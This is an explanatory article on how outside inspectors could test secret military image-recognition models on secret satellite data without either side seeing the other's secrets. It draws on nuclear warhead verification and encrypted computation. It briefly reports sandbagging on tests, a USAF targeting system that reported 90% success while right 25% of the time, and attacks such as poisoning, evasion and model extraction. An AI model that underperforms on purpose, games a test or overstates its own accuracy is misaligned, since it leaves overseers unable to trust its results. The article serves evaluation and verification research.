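# Testing military AI models on secret data without showing the data to the evaluator

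## The problem: a secret model, secret images and an outside verifier

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI models to pick out vehicles, ships and missile launchers in satellite images. In principle, a tester only has to run such a model on images whose contents the tester already knows and count how many of the objects it finds. Doing this for an outside party is harder because the test images and the model are usually secret, and the score may be too. No full test of this kind on secret military images appears to have been made public, though nuclear inspectors, cryptographers, chip makers and government laboratories have each worked on parts of the problem.

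The following example, used throughout, is invented. A state, the *data owner*, has 1,000 satellite images. Of these, 200 each show one of its mobile missile launchers, which are trucks that carry and fire ballistic missiles, and the other 800 show none. Another party, perhaps a rival government, is the *model owner* and has a model that searches such images for launchers. An outside inspectorate, the *verifier* or evaluator, must report only whether the model finds at least 100 of the 200 launchers. This is the same as reporting whether the model's *recall*, the share of the objects present that it finds, is at least 50%.

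Recall alone is a poor test. A model that flags every image finds all 200 launchers, and one that flips a coin for each image passes slightly more than half the time. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a model owner who knows the evaluator will look at the true positive rate (another name for recall) can deliberately raise it at the expense of other measures. Any serious version of the agreement would therefore also cap the false alarms among the 800 empty images.

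### Why each side wants the answer, and what it must hide

The state wants to know whether it can still hide its mobile nuclear launchers, because a nuclear force on trucks survives a first strike by being hard to find. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn that satellites and machine learning, combined with other new technologies, could let an adversary identify and track mobile launchers, which would weaken deterrence and might start an arms race. Igor Morić, a researcher at Princeton, says in Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* that if the United States had up-to-the-minute knowledge of where China's mobile launchers were, China might be unable to retaliate, and nuclear use could become more likely.

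*Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that if US surveillance keeps improving, a US strike in the 2030s could leave China's mobile force with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads, even if that force had grown and was on high alert. The estimate depends on how likely US sensors are to detect a launcher, and those probabilities come from a 2020 study. A measured recall figure would be a reason to revise them.

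The model owner has its own reason to want an honest test. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that learned to recognise targets from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a sensor tracking several missiles from nearly overhead, it was right 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. The episode became public in 2021, and SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), which argues for faster adoption, now calls the technology for tracking vehicles, vessels and launchers mature. Both accounts can be true, because a model can be very good on the images its developers had and poor on someone else's. The owner's word is therefore not enough evidence of how well the model works.

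The inspectorate might need the answer to run a treaty. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose that the United States and Russia monitor each other's nuclear forces by satellite, since Russia no longer accepts regular on-site inspections. Analysts would count mobile launchers in their garrisons, and algorithms would do part of the monitoring. Both parties would have to agree that the software works, but neither would want to hand over its best images to prove it.

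An image of a launcher reveals where the launcher stood, how its crew tried to hide it and how good the camera is. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a secret US image of a failed Iranian rocket launch. Morić and Korda recount that outside analysts compared the angle and shadows with a public database of satellites and concluded that the picture probably came from USA 224, a US reconnaissance satellite. The analysts also learned that satellites of its type could capture detail of 10 centimetres or better, about three times sharper than most high-resolution commercial satellites. Brumfiel (2022) reported in *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows* that the US government declassified the image only in 2022.

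Even commercial images can be sensitive. In April 2026 Khomenko reported in United24 Media that, according to a US intelligence assessment, Iran was using satellite images tagged by a Chinese company's AI to plan strikes on American bases. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) describes a request the US made to private firms in November, prompted by fear of such use.

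The model owner hides its model mainly because an enemy who understands it can learn to fool it. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), a conference poster on satellite monitoring, lists four threats: poisoning a model's training data, evading the model, inferring its data and extracting the model itself. On evasion, Fetter and Sankaran review experiments in which changes too small for a person to notice made an image classifier give the wrong answer. The same changes often worked on other classifiers, and attackers could devise them by watching only the labels that a model assigned. So hiding the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is not enough. If the state learned which of its 200 launchers the model missed, it would learn how to hide launchers from the model. A stolen model may also expose the owner's pictures. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that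 researchers have repeatedly extracted training data from finished models.

### Who owns the images

The task changes a great deal with the owner of the test data.

In the first case, the inspectorate owns the images, so it knows what they show and can choose and label them itself. It worries that the model owner will see them and train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard to avoid because an evaluator who tests a company's model through the company's own servers exposes the test questions in plain text. The paper cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial of this arrangement in which the UK AI Safety Institute supplied a set of biology questions and the AI company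 Anthropic supplied a model, both of them public stand-ins for secret ones.

The model owner may instead hold the images too, as when an armed force tests its own model on its own reconnaissance archive. Secrecy is then easy, since the owner doesn't have to share the model or the images with anyone. It is harder for the verifier to trust the result, because the owner could have trained the model on the same images, left out the difficult ones or mislabelled some.

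Beers and Toner describe a civilian case in which the video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to develop their code with. The company then reviewed the code and let it run on the real data, which the researchers never saw. The researchers found that the recommendation algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Such a result is useful when the platform cooperates willingly, but it would be less convincing for a missile force, because Beers and Toner still list safeguards against deleted logs and swapped models as future work.

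In the launcher example, a third party owns the images. MedPerf, a platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, already supports a similar arrangement in medicine, evaluating models on data that never leave the institution holding them. Hospitals generally want the test to be accurate, but a state testing a rival's model on images of its own launchers may prefer a low score, to show that its deterrent is safe, or a high one, to support a demand for limits on such models. It can choose images that favor the result it wants. It also has to protect the images from both the model owner and the inspectorate.

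When the model owner or a third party holds the data, the verifier has to vouch for a score on images it never sees. It cannot check, for example, that an image labelled as showing a launcher actually shows one. This is the harder and less studied case, and the one that matters most for military models, because few states would give a foreign inspectorate their launcher images.

### The mutual privacy problem

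Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict between two actors, a model owner M and an evaluator E. Each knows a set of information, I_M and I_E, and these sets may overlap. Each also has a private set, P_M ⊂ I_M and P_E ⊂ I_E, which it wants to keep from the other, so that P_M ∩ I_E = ∅ and P_E ∩ I_M = ∅. Each has a required set as well, R_M ⊂ I_E and R_E ⊂ I_M, which is the information it demands from the other for the evaluation.

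A privacy problem exists if P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅, meaning the evaluator demands something the model owner wants to hide, or if P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅, meaning the model owner demands something the evaluator wants to hide. If both intersections are nonempty, the problem is mutual. The paper's explanation of the first formula in words swaps the two parties, but the reading here follows the sets as defined.

When the inspectorate owns the images, P_M contains the weights and P_E contains the images. The inspectorate demands to know that it is testing the right model, and the obvious way to check is to inspect the weights, so P_M ∩ R_E is nonempty. The model owner demands assurance that the inspectorate is running the agreed test and not probing the model to copy it. The obvious way to get that assurance is to log the inspectorate's inputs, which means seeing the images, so P_E ∩ R_M is also nonempty.

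If the model owner holds the images, the second intersection may be empty, because the inspectorate has little left to hide (unless it keeps its scoring method secret, which evaluators disagree about). If it is empty, the problem is one-sided by this definition, but no easier, because everything the inspectorate needs to check now lies inside P_M.

The definition doesn't include a third-party data owner, but it extends naturally to one. Here D is the state, and R_XY is what X demands from Y. The inspectorate wants evidence that the 200 launchers are real (R_ED), and the model owner wants evidence that the images are a fair test (R_MD). Both demands conflict with P_D. The state wants to examine the model's code in case it secretly sends the images out (R_DM), and the inspectorate wants to identify the model's version (R_EM). Both conflict with P_M. None of these four conflicts involves the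 inspectorate's own secrets.

The problem can be solved in principle, because Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information. The inspectorate needs a true answer to one question and good grounds for believing it, and the images and weights matter to it only as a means to that. If a method can supply those grounds directly, R_ED and R_EM shrink until they no longer overlap with anything private.

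### Four hurdles and five components

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives this aim the general name *structured transparency*, which means that a system enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what and when, and what they can do with it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to AI and lists four obstacles.

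The *copy problem* is that whoever receives information controls it from then on. If the state sends its images to the inspectorate, it cannot take them back. The *bundling problem* is that sharing one fact also reveals others. Bluemke and colleagues give the example of a driving licence, which shows a barman the holder's name and address when he only needs to know whether the holder is old enough to drink. To show that an image contains a launcher, the state would ordinarily have to show the image, which would also reveal the hiding place and the sharpness of the camera.

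The *edit problem*, absent from the 2020 list, is that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on. The state could erase its best-hidden launchers from the images, and the model owner could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. A trusted intermediary who saw everything could deal with all three problems, but someone would then have to watch the intermediary, which is the *recursive oversight problem*. In the launcher example, a small office that held both the model and the images would be an obvious target for every intelligence service involved.

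Bluemke and colleagues break the remedy into five components and use a letter to explain them. *Input privacy* lets someone process information without being able to read it, as an envelope lets the postal service deliver a letter without reading it. *Output privacy* stops the recipient from working out the inputs from the result, as a letter writer does by leaving things out. A computation that hid its inputs perfectly while it ran, and then printed the coordinates of every launcher, would have input privacy but no output privacy.

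*Input verification* shows that the inputs came from the right source, and *output verification* shows that they were processed as agreed. *Flow governance* determines who can change the arrangement. In the launcher example, it would stop any party from secretly rerunning the test with different images until it got the result it wanted.

### What a sound test requires

For the launcher test, the components give four requirements. The test must use the right model and the right data (input verification), run the right computation (output verification), and reveal nothing beyond the agreed output (input and output privacy). Several tools help meet one or more of these requirements.

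The model owner can publish a *commitment* to its weights, and the state can publish one to its labelled images. A commitment is a cryptographic value that ties its publisher to a specific file without revealing the file, so any later swap is detectable.

Four tools bear on the computation and its secrecy:

- A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a chip that keeps its memory encrypted, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The model and the images could meet inside one, as they did in pilots with other data in 2024 and 2026. The enclave can issue an *attestation*, a report signed with a key built into the chip, which states what software it is running. Each party can check that report before sending in its secrets.
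- *Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In the textbook case, two millionaires find out who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. It needs a great deal of message traffic between the parties.
- *Homomorphic encryption* allows calculation on data while they stay encrypted, so a model could search images that its owner cannot see. It needs heavy computation, and it does not automatically protect the model. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) presents a design for genetic data that makes no claim to keep the model secret, because the data owner sees intermediate results along the way.
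- A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here would be that the committed model finds at least 100 launchers in the committed images. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data markets, has one form of proof that hides the weights while the data are public and another that hides the data while the weights are public. The launcher test would have to hide both at once.

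With all four, the output itself can still reveal secret information. A pass or fail reveals less than an exact count, which reveals much less than a list of the launchers found, but even a one-word result could help an enemy. *Differential privacy* adds a measured amount of noise to a published result so that it reveals little about any single record. This guarantee can be proved, but the noise makes the result less accurate. A model that found 101 launchers and should have passed could fail.

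The other weak points arise before anyone commits to a file. A verifier cannot tell from a commitment whether the committed model is the one in service, or whether it is performing at its full ability. *Sandbagging* is when a model scores below its real ability on a test, either by its owner's design or through its own behaviour. A government that wants to reassure a rival has an obvious motive for it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls differently on the road.

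The data raise the same difficulty, but cryptography helps less here. A digital signature made when the satellite took the picture could show that nobody had edited it since, but not that the truck in it was a launcher. Russia and Ukraine have both put out inflatable and wooden tanks to deceive sensors, and Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on its runways. A state that wanted a misleading score could photograph decoys, or park its real launchers in the open for the day. An inspectorate that never sees the images would need some other reason to believe that the 200 launchers are real and that the state hid them as it would in a crisis.

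## Nuclear warhead inspection: confirming an object without learning its design

Arms inspectors faced the same problem with nuclear warheads. A country that agrees to dismantle warheads has to show that the objects it hands over are real warheads, but an inspector who examined one closely enough to be sure would also learn its design.

### The INF Treaty: measuring as little as possible

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, but did not cover the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hold an SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors could tell the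 two missiles apart by measuring the fast neutrons coming out of a canister, because three warheads emit a different pattern from one.

In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each type, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. On later visits, inspectors compared each canister with the benchmark. The missile counted as permitted if the readings differed by no more than 50%; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings were.

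A measurement with a tolerance of 50% can distinguish one warhead from three but reveals little about how a warhead is built. DeVolpi (1989), in *Arms Control Treaty Verification*, explains that negotiators authorised inspectors to collect only the information needed to verify the treaty. No state would agree to an image sharp enough to show the size of a warhead's key components. According to Sandia Lab News, inspectors later used the same equipment under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

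These treaties mostly let inspectors count missiles, submarines and bombers and infer the number of warheads from them. A treaty that also limited warheads in storage would require inspectors to examine the warheads themselves. They could not distinguish a real warhead from a carefully made fake with only a rough neutron count.

### Information barriers, and why the box is hard to trust

One method is an *information barrier*, a closed box that takes a detailed, secret measurement, analyses it automatically and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

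The box can run two kinds of test. An *attribute* test checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. A *template* test compares the object's radiation with that of a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) points out that an attribute test is easier to cheat than a template test, because once the two sides have fixed the thresholds, the host (the country under inspection) knows which fakes will pass. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a template system from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that identifies warheads from just 16 numbers. Technicians at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, began using its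 predecessor in 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers.

Both sides must be able to trust the box. The host has to be sure that it leaks nothing, which Glaser and colleagues call *certification*. The inspector has to be sure that it works as designed and that the light reflects a real measurement, which they call *authentication*. The host usually keeps the box between inspections and so has time to tamper with it. If the host wired the green light straight to a battery, the inspector couldn't tell by looking at the light.

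In *Hardware Security at the Limit*, Glaser (2018) proposed building the box around the 6502, a 1970s processor, and storing the secret data on punched cards. Engineers designed the chip long before anyone thought of using it for such measurements, so neither side has much reason to suspect a hidden switch.

### The zero-knowledge protocol, step by step

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, tried to avoid the need for the box by designing a measurement whose result contains no secret. They explained the idea with marbles in a 2012 paper. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and pouring that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets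 in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts both. If the totals match, he can be fairly confident that the bags matched, but he doesn't know how many marbles were in them.

In the warhead version, neutrons take the place of marbles. A neutron source sends a beam through the object onto an array of *bubble detectors*, tubes of tiny liquid droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors contain no electronics that anyone could tamper with. On its own, the pattern of bubbles would be a kind of X-ray picture of the warhead, and highly secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out a procedure that keeps this picture from ever appearing:

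1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a deployment site. The host seals it and the item under test in containers, and both sides track them to the inspection site.
2. The two sides agree on a number, N_max, which is roughly the count a detector would reach with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces which detector positions and container orientations to measure.
4. The host, who knows the design, works out the count N_exp that a genuine warhead would add at each position. It then secretly preloads a pair of detectors for that position with N_pre = N_max − N_exp bubbles each.
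5. The inspector decides which detector of each pair goes with the reference warhead and which with the item under test.
6. The host runs the beam on both objects, and the inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector should show about N_max.

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2015 talk by Glaser and Goldston, used a limit of 5,000 bubbles. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 3,000 bubbles at one position. The host preloads 2,000, so the detector ends at about 5,000. Neutron counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count, here √5,000 or about 71. A fake that lets more neutrons through and adds 3,400 bubbles brings the total to about 5,400, more than five standard deviations too high.

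A genuine warhead's result reveals nothing about its design because both sides know the result in advance. At a position where the warhead adds only 1,200 bubbles, the host preloads 3,800, and the total is again about 5,000. The random variation in the total must not reveal the design either. If the host preloaded exactly 2,000 bubbles every time, only the 3,000 from the beam would vary, with a standard deviation of about 55, and an inspector who saw enough repeats could infer the 3,000 from that spread. The host therefore varies the preload randomly, as if it too came from a neutron beam, so that the total has the same spread at every position.

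The host might try to hide the fake by preloading 1,600 instead, since 1,600 + 3,400 = 5,000. But the inspector may put that detector behind the reference warhead, where its total would be 4,600. A host that prepares one detector for each object has a one-in-two chance of avoiding detection in each round, and a one-in-32 chance of avoiding it in all five. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

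A failed test can leak information about the object's design. An inspector who sees the count of 5,400 learns that the object lets through 400 more neutrons than the reference at that spot, and the differences across the array form a partial picture. Glaser and colleagues accept this, and guarantee secrecy only to a host that follows the protocol. But an accident could reveal an honest host's secret too. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detector would show only the preload of 2,000, and the inspector could subtract it from the expected total of 5,000 to get the secret count of 3,000.

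The first evidence that the method catches fakes came from simulations of the British Test Object, a set of nested shells that contains tungsten but no nuclear material. In the 2013 simulation, Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten rings with lead. They set the threshold so that 5% of genuine items would fail and need retesting. With 60 to 65 detectors, their best simple test missed fewer than 1% of the fakes. In later simulations, the method detected the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total. Philippe et al. (2016) built a working version with real detectors, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They too note that a fake's result is no longer zero-knowledge.

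### What the Sandia reviewers objected to

In September 2014 a panel of experts in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control reviewed the protocol at Sandia. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) liked that the inspector chooses detectors at the last minute, which builds confidence even when the host controls the equipment. But they thought the comparison with cryptography quickly failed.

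The panel's main objection concerns the reference warhead. The protocol shows only that objects match each other, so a host could pass every test with identical empty containers. To rule this out, the inspector needs one object known to be a warhead and must keep track of it between inspections. Taking that object from a deployed missile helps, but the panel saw no way to do without a reference warhead.

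The motives are also more complicated than in cryptography, where the prover only wants to convince the verifier. A host might fail a test on purpose, as a threat or to keep others guessing. The panel recalled that Saddam Hussein said he wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons. In a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof, the verifier cannot use the proof to convince anyone else, which protects the prover. But treaty partners usually want a proof that convinces outsiders, because they need to show other countries that they are not faking the result together.

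*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, the panel's conference paper by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, describes further practical problems. Cryptographers can repeat a challenge until the chance of successful cheating is tiny, but a neutron measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, and more than a few tens of measurements per object seemed unrealistic. If the object is slightly out of line with the preload, its edges show up in the result. Even when each test passes, small errors of the same kind could add up over many inspections and slowly reveal the design. Inspectors would also want to see the system reject a fake to be sure it works, but that demonstration would itself leak information.

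Some of these leaks have partial remedies. Glaser and colleagues had already noted that the host could shuffle the detectors before anyone counted them, so that the inspector would learn that a difference existed but not where. Glaser and Goldston also proposed photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host would then check the detectors in private and release them only if they held no secret, and the inspector would compare them with the developed photographs to make sure nobody had altered them. The film serves as a commitment, like a commitment to a model's weights. Marleau and colleagues warn, though, that letting the host withhold results undoes some of the benefit of the inspector's free choice.

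### The 2025 demonstration

Peter Marleau, one of the reviewers, later worked on a different design. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*, he argues that a measurement is hard to trust when the host must carry out so much of it. The preloaded detectors contribute to this problem because they contain secrets and the inspector cannot examine them beforehand.

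His team's system, called CONFIDANTE, needs no preload. A single neutron detector sits inside a rotating mask, and the host places two objects on opposite sides of it. Each half of the mask has openings where the opposite half is solid. In the simplest version, one half is entirely open and the other entirely solid. Suppose each object adds 900 counts through the open half and 100 through the solid half. The total is 1,000, and it is still 1,000 after half a turn, when the open half faces the other object. If the second object added only 720 and 80, the total would be 980 in one position and 820 in the other. So a steady count means the objects match, without showing what either looks like.

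*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory test of the system. An alarm goes off if the total count falls outside agreed limits, and the inspector sees only the alarm's status, not the count. The project's *Final Summary Report* (Marleau, 2025) describes the test objects, which were two equally strong radiation sources moved in circles so that over time each resembled a ring. Both rings in a matching pair had a radius of 5, 10 or 15 centimetres, while in a mismatched pair one ring's radius was 2 centimetres larger.

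Over twenty trials on simple rings, the alarm rates for mismatched pairs agreed with the model's predictions within the margin of error. Sweany and colleagues judged these rates large enough to encourage a state to comply. In August 2025, the team took the system and a gamma-ray version, COGNIZANT, to Pantex and measured two assemblies that resembled nuclear weapons but had no high explosives or electrical parts. Marleau reports that both systems collected enough data from both assemblies to demonstrate a match and a mismatch.

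The inspector can examine this equipment before, during and after the measurement, which makes authentication much easier, but the method still requires a trusted warhead. Marleau also warns that small fluctuations as the edges of the mask pass the detector could reveal design information if someone saved the data from many runs.

### A Chinese scheme without a reference warhead

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposes replacing the reference warhead with a neural network. A neutron source triggers fission in the object, and the resulting neutrons pass through a plastic plate with 400 holes before reaching 1,024 bubble detectors. The host fills 60% of the holes with plastic rods in a random pattern that the inspector doesn't know. The rods scramble the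 pattern the detectors record, and the neural network then classifies the object as real or fake.

The researchers trained the network on computer simulations. The examples of real warheads included a published model with 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. To make fakes, they cut the uranium's enrichment to 49% or removed 4 kilograms of it. They also simulated loose pieces with the same mass and enrichment as a real warhead. They wanted the network to class these as real, which would be a sign that it had not learned the warhead's shape.

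That choice protects the design, but it makes the scheme an attribute test, which checks only that enough weapons-grade uranium is present. A host could keep its warhead and present loose uranium instead. The paper gives no accuracy figure and reports no attempt to reconstruct a design from the scrambled readings. The inspector also has to rely on a classifier trained on simulations of material the host declared, and so would first have to establish that the classifier works.

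### What carries over to AI models

The narrow question used in warhead inspection carries over well to model testing. INF inspectors checked only whether a canister held one warhead or three, and the launcher test checks only whether the model finds at least 100 of 200 launchers. It would also help to let the inspectorate choose what to check after the state had committed to its images. The inspectorate could then open a few at random, as INF inspectors opened a canister. If 20 of the 200 launchers were decoys, ten opened images would include at least one decoy about two times in three. The state would have to reveal around nine real hiding places, and the inspectors would have to be able to recognise a decoy.

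Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested in 2014 that their technique might extend to computations on confidential data. Their protocol reveals nothing because both sides already know the result that a genuine warhead always produces. But nobody knows in advance whether the model will find 100 launchers, so the inspectorate learns something new even from an honest test.

The template is harder to replace. A warhead inspection checks whether two objects are the same. This is easy for computer files, since a commitment can show that two copies of a model match exactly. But the launcher test measures how well a model performs, and there is no reference model that all sides accept as the standard. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with the INF neutron readings, which trained experts could check against objective standards.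 They judge that methods for examining a neural network's internal workings are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

Testing a model also brings back the problem of trusting the electronics in the box. Bubble detectors work without electronics, but a model needs a computer. A 1970s processor is far too slow to run a modern image model, so both sides would have to trust recent chips, which are much more complex.

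A warhead is a single heavy object that inspectors can tag, follow and watch being taken apart. The owner of an AI model can copy it in minutes, keep a better version elsewhere and retrain the tested one the next day. Seals and custody records would not prevent any of this, so inspectors would need some other way to check which model was in service, and would need to test the model again whenever the owner changed it.

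## Computing on encrypted images: medical scans and private benchmarks

Cryptography lets two parties test an AI model without the kind of shared, trusted box that warhead inspectors had to agree on. Each side runs its half of the calculation on its own computer and sends the other only numbers that look random. The closest civilian match to the launcher test is a hospital that wants to buy a model for reading X-rays. The hospital should first try the model on its own patients' scans, but privacy rules may keep those scans in the building, and the company selling the model doesn't want to hand over the weights.

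### The 2021 chest X-ray trial

*Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (Soin, Bhatu and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this on 1,149 chest X-rays from seven sites in the United States and India. The model had 7 million parameters and looked for conditions such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs in images of 320 × 320 pixels. One virtual machine stood in for the company and held the weights, and another stood in for the hospital and held the scans. A program called CrypTFlow2 converted the model into a protocol that the two machines ran together. The researchers also ran the model without encryption to see whether the results changed.

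Encryption made almost no difference to the model's accuracy. Accuracy here means the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random scan with a condition than to a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.89 on the first 668 images and 0.90 on the other 481, with or without encryption. For single conditions, the encrypted and unencrypted results differed by at most 0.02, well within the margin of error.

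Each encrypted image took 15 minutes to process, compared with 0.3 seconds for the unencrypted model, and required 60 gigabytes of traffic between the machines, although an X-ray file is only 0.3 megabytes. At that rate, 1,000 launcher images would take ten days and 60 terabytes. Soin and colleagues thought the delay was acceptable because the legal agreements for sharing scans can take weeks or months. The model came from a public competition and the researchers ran both machines, so nobody in the trial had a reason to cheat.

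### Splitting a number into random shares

CrypTFlow2 is a form of secure multi-party computation, and most such systems rely on *secret sharing*. The owner of a number splits it into two random-looking shares that add up to it. Sums wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. The limit here is 1,000, but real systems use much larger ones.

Suppose one pixel of a launcher image has a brightness of 120. The state draws the random number 845, sends it to the model owner and keeps 275. The two shares add up to 1,120, which wraps around to 120. The model owner learns nothing about the pixel from 845, because the state was equally likely to draw that number whatever the pixel's brightness. The model owner splits one of its weights, 3, in the same way, sending 610 to the state and keeping 393.

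Addition takes little work because neither side has to send a message. Suppose a second pixel has a brightness of 50, with shares of 350 for the state and 700 for the model owner. The state adds its two pixel shares and gets 625. The model owner adds its own and gets 1,545, which wraps around to 545. Together, 625 and 545 make 1,170, which wraps around to 170, the correct sum.

Multiplying the pixel by the weight is harder, because (275 + 845) × (610 + 393) includes products such as 275 × 393, and no single party knows both numbers. *SecureV2X* (2025), a system for private object detection in road traffic, uses a standard remedy called a *Beaver triple*. A helper picks two random numbers a and b, works out c = ab, and gives each party a share of all three. To keep the arithmetic short, let a = 20, b = 2 and c = 40. The steps are then:

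1. The parties use their shares to reveal two differences, e = x − a and d = w − b, where x is the pixel and w the weight. Here e = 120 − 20 = 100 and d = 3 − 2 = 1. These tell them nothing about x or w, because neither party knows a or b.
2. They use the identity xw = c + eb + da + ed, which here gives 40 + 200 + 20 + 100 = 360.
3. Because e and d are now public, each party can work out its own share of that sum alone.

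Every multiplication of two secret values requires a fresh triple and an exchange of messages, though the parties can send the messages for a whole layer of the neural network together.

The non-linear steps need more communication. A common one, called ReLU, keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Neither party can tell from its share whether the number is positive, so the parties have to convert their shares into binary and exchange messages to work through the bits. In *SecureV2X*, the smallest detector needed about 78 rounds of messages and 152 megabytes for each image of 288 × 288 pixels. If a message and its reply took 40 milliseconds, as they might between distant cities, the waiting alone would add about three seconds per image. The parties could avoid this delay by each bringing their own machine to the same building.

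The inspectorate could act as the helper in the launcher test, since the helper never needs to see a pixel or a weight. But both sides would have to trust it, because if it told the model owner the value of a, the model owner could add e and recover the pixel. Soin and colleagues criticised systems with such a third party for this reason, and CrypTFlow2 does not use one.

### Homomorphic encryption and its growing noise

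With homomorphic encryption, the parties don't have to exchange messages at every layer. The state encrypts its image and sends it to the model owner, who runs the whole model on the encrypted image and returns an encrypted answer. In a small example from Soin and colleagues, a hospital encrypts two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The company multiplies each by one of its weights and adds the results, which gives an encryption of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Only the hospital can decrypt the result, and the weights never leave the company.

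Noise makes it difficult to compute on encrypted images. *Orion* (Ebel, Garimella and Reagen, 2023) describes CKKS, a widely used scheme that adds a small random error to every number it encrypts. Multiplication makes these errors grow. If 120 becomes 120.01 and 3 becomes 3.01, their product is about 361.23 instead of 360, and the next multiplication starts from that larger error.

CKKS also stores each number multiplied by a large scaling factor, Δ. The product of two numbers is therefore scaled by Δ², and the computer divides it by roughly Δ to restore the scale. Each division uses up one of a limited number of *levels*. When the levels run out, the computer must refresh the encrypted number by a slow procedure called *bootstrapping*. In *Orion*, a refreshed number has ten levels. CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers around, so the computer approximates ReLU with polynomials, and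 a single ReLU uses 14 levels. A 20-layer network needed 37 bootstrapping operations per image, and a 50-layer network needed 351, even with a non-linear step that took less computation.

Many researchers save time by using simpler polynomials and retraining the model to suit them. *Peregrine* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for YOLOv5, a family of object detectors. The standard detection score fell from 0.280 to 0.257 for the smallest version and from 0.507 to 0.477 for the largest. A company selling a private service might accept such a loss, but it is more serious in a test because the score describes a retrained copy of the model. If the original finds 102 launchers when deployed, the encrypted copy might find only 97.

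Secret sharing largely avoids this problem. The largest detector in *SecureV2X* had a recall of 64.6% with secret sharing and 64.7% without. Homomorphic encryption can also come close to the accuracy of the unencrypted model if the polynomials are accurate enough, but more accurate polynomials take longer to compute.

### TRUCE: benchmarks that the model owner never sees

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, applied these methods to AI benchmarks, whose questions often leak into training data. Their open-source platform offers five arrangements, depending on whom the parties trust:

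- If they trust the model owner, it receives the test questions and promises not to train on them.
- If they trust the data owner, it receives the model, runs the test and reports the score.
- If they trust a third party, it receives both.
- If they trust a chip maker's hardware, the model and the data meet in a secure enclave.
- If they trust nobody, they use EzPC, a toolkit for secure multi-party computation.

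Trusting any of the three parties would expose the images, the weights or both, so only the enclave and cryptography would suit the launcher test.

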